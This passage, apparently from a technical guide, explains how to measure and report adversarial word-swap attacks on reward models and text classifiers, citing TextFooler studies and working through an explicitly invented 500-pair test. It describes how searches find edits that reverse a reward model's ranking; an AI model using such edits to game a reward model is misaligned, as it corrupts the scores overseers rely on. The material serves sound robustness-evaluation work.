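Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, report a corrected rate of this kind, which they call the "real attack success rate". Five people rated each edited text from 1 to 4 on whether its meaning was similar to the original's, and texts with an average rating of 2.5 or more counted as valid. The study compared several models for TextFooler's similarity filter, including the usual Universal Sentence Encoder and a new encoder the researchers built from seven text classifiers. The valid shares below are calculated from the other two columns.

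| Dataset | Similarity filter | Raw success | Valid share | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Universal Sentence Encoder | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Film-review sentences | New encoder | 89.0% | 69% | 61.4% |
| Business reviews | Universal Sentence Encoder | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Business reviews | New encoder | 87.4% | 42% | 36.7% |

The raw success rate is lower with the new encoder than with the older one on both datasets, but the real success rate is clearly higher. The new encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the older encoder. But some of its classifiers were trained on film and business reviews, so it may be worse at detecting a changed dose or date.

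These results also show how much the raters' instructions matter. With its usual encoder, TextFooler has a real success rate of 41.5% on film-review sentences, whereas the tightened version by Morris and colleagues succeeded on 10.6% of sentences from the same collection. The classifiers differed, and the tightened filters rejected some good edits. Herel and colleagues also set an easier test by asking about "similar" meaning and telling raters to ignore typos and grammatical inconsistencies. For a reward model, ignoring these errors would hide some of the damage that the score should reflect.

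### When the corrected rate is too low

The correction treats an invalid success as a failure. But most searches stop at their first success, so an invalid edit can end the search before it reaches a valid one.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a search tries up to 20 permitted edits on each response, one at a time, and stops at the first that reverses the ranking. Under the earlier figures, each try has a 3.0% chance of reversing the ranking with an invalid edit and a 1.9% chance of reversing it with a valid one, or 4.9% in total. If the tries are independent, the search succeeds on 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%, of responses. Since 39% of those successes use valid edits, the corrected rate is 25%. A search that continued past invalid edits, within the same limit of 20, would find a valid edit that reverses the ranking on 1 − 0.981²⁰, or 32%, of responses.

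In the example with 500 pairs, the 18% is therefore a cautious estimate of how often this attack could find a valid edit. For a better estimate, the tester can resume the search on the pairs whose edits the raters rejected, excluding those edits. Having people rate edits at every step would be slow, so a language model could screen them during the search and people could rate only the final ones.

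A better search can also find successful edits where the first search found none. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) kept the filter settings of an earlier attack on classifiers but used a beam search and a different rule for choosing edits. Their success rate was up to 19.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier attacks'. These are raw success rates, so some of the additional successes may come from invalid edits.

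### What a report should state

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the edits and how the search was run. The table lists the information readers need, with entries for an invented test that continues the 500-pair example.

| What to state | Why readers need it | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and limit | One edit can count differently in characters, words and tokens | At most 8 replaced words, compared with the original response |
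| Filter and threshold | The same number can be strict in one setup and loose in another | Two-way entailment on each changed sentence, minimum probability 0.9 |
| Search effort | A small search can make a weak model look robust | Beam of 4 versions, at most 2,000 scored variants per response |
| Valid share | Successes contain more bad edits than the filter's overall error rate suggests | 45 of 100 sampled successes, five blind raters each, ties allowed |
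| Random-edit control | It separates the effect of searching from the effect of editing | 20 reversals in 500 pairs, 12 of them valid |
| Success at several budgets | A single budget is arbitrary | See the next table |

For the control, the tester makes the same number of permitted swaps in each response but chooses them without looking at the scores. Berger and colleagues used a similar random baseline, but theirs keeps only swaps that move the classifier in the desired direction. When they let it continue sampling, it fooled the film-review classifier on 17.3% of texts under strict filters, compared with 20.6% for a greedy search. When the gap is this small, the greedy search adds little, and the result mostly reflects which swaps the filters allow.

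In the invented test, the tester repeats the attack with lower limits on the number of replaced words and has people rate up to 100 successes at each limit.

| Most words replaced | Raw success | Valid among rated successes | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% (40 pairs) | 32 of 40 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 17% (85 pairs) | 58 of 85 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 28% (140 pairs) | 55 of 100 | 15.4% |
| 8 | 40% (200 pairs) | 45 of 100 | 18.0% |

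Raising the limit from 4 words to 8 adds 12 points to the raw success rate but only 2.6 points to the corrected rate, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the extra successes come from edits that made the response worse. A second table that kept the limit at 8 words and increased the number of scored variants would show whether the search had stopped finding new successes by 2,000 variants.

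The tester could summarize the result like this: "With up to 8 replaced words and 2,000 scored variants per response, the attack pushed the better response's score below the worse one's in 40% of pairs. After removing edits that raters found harmful, the rate was 18% (95% interval 14% to 22%), compared with 2.4% for random edits under the same limits."
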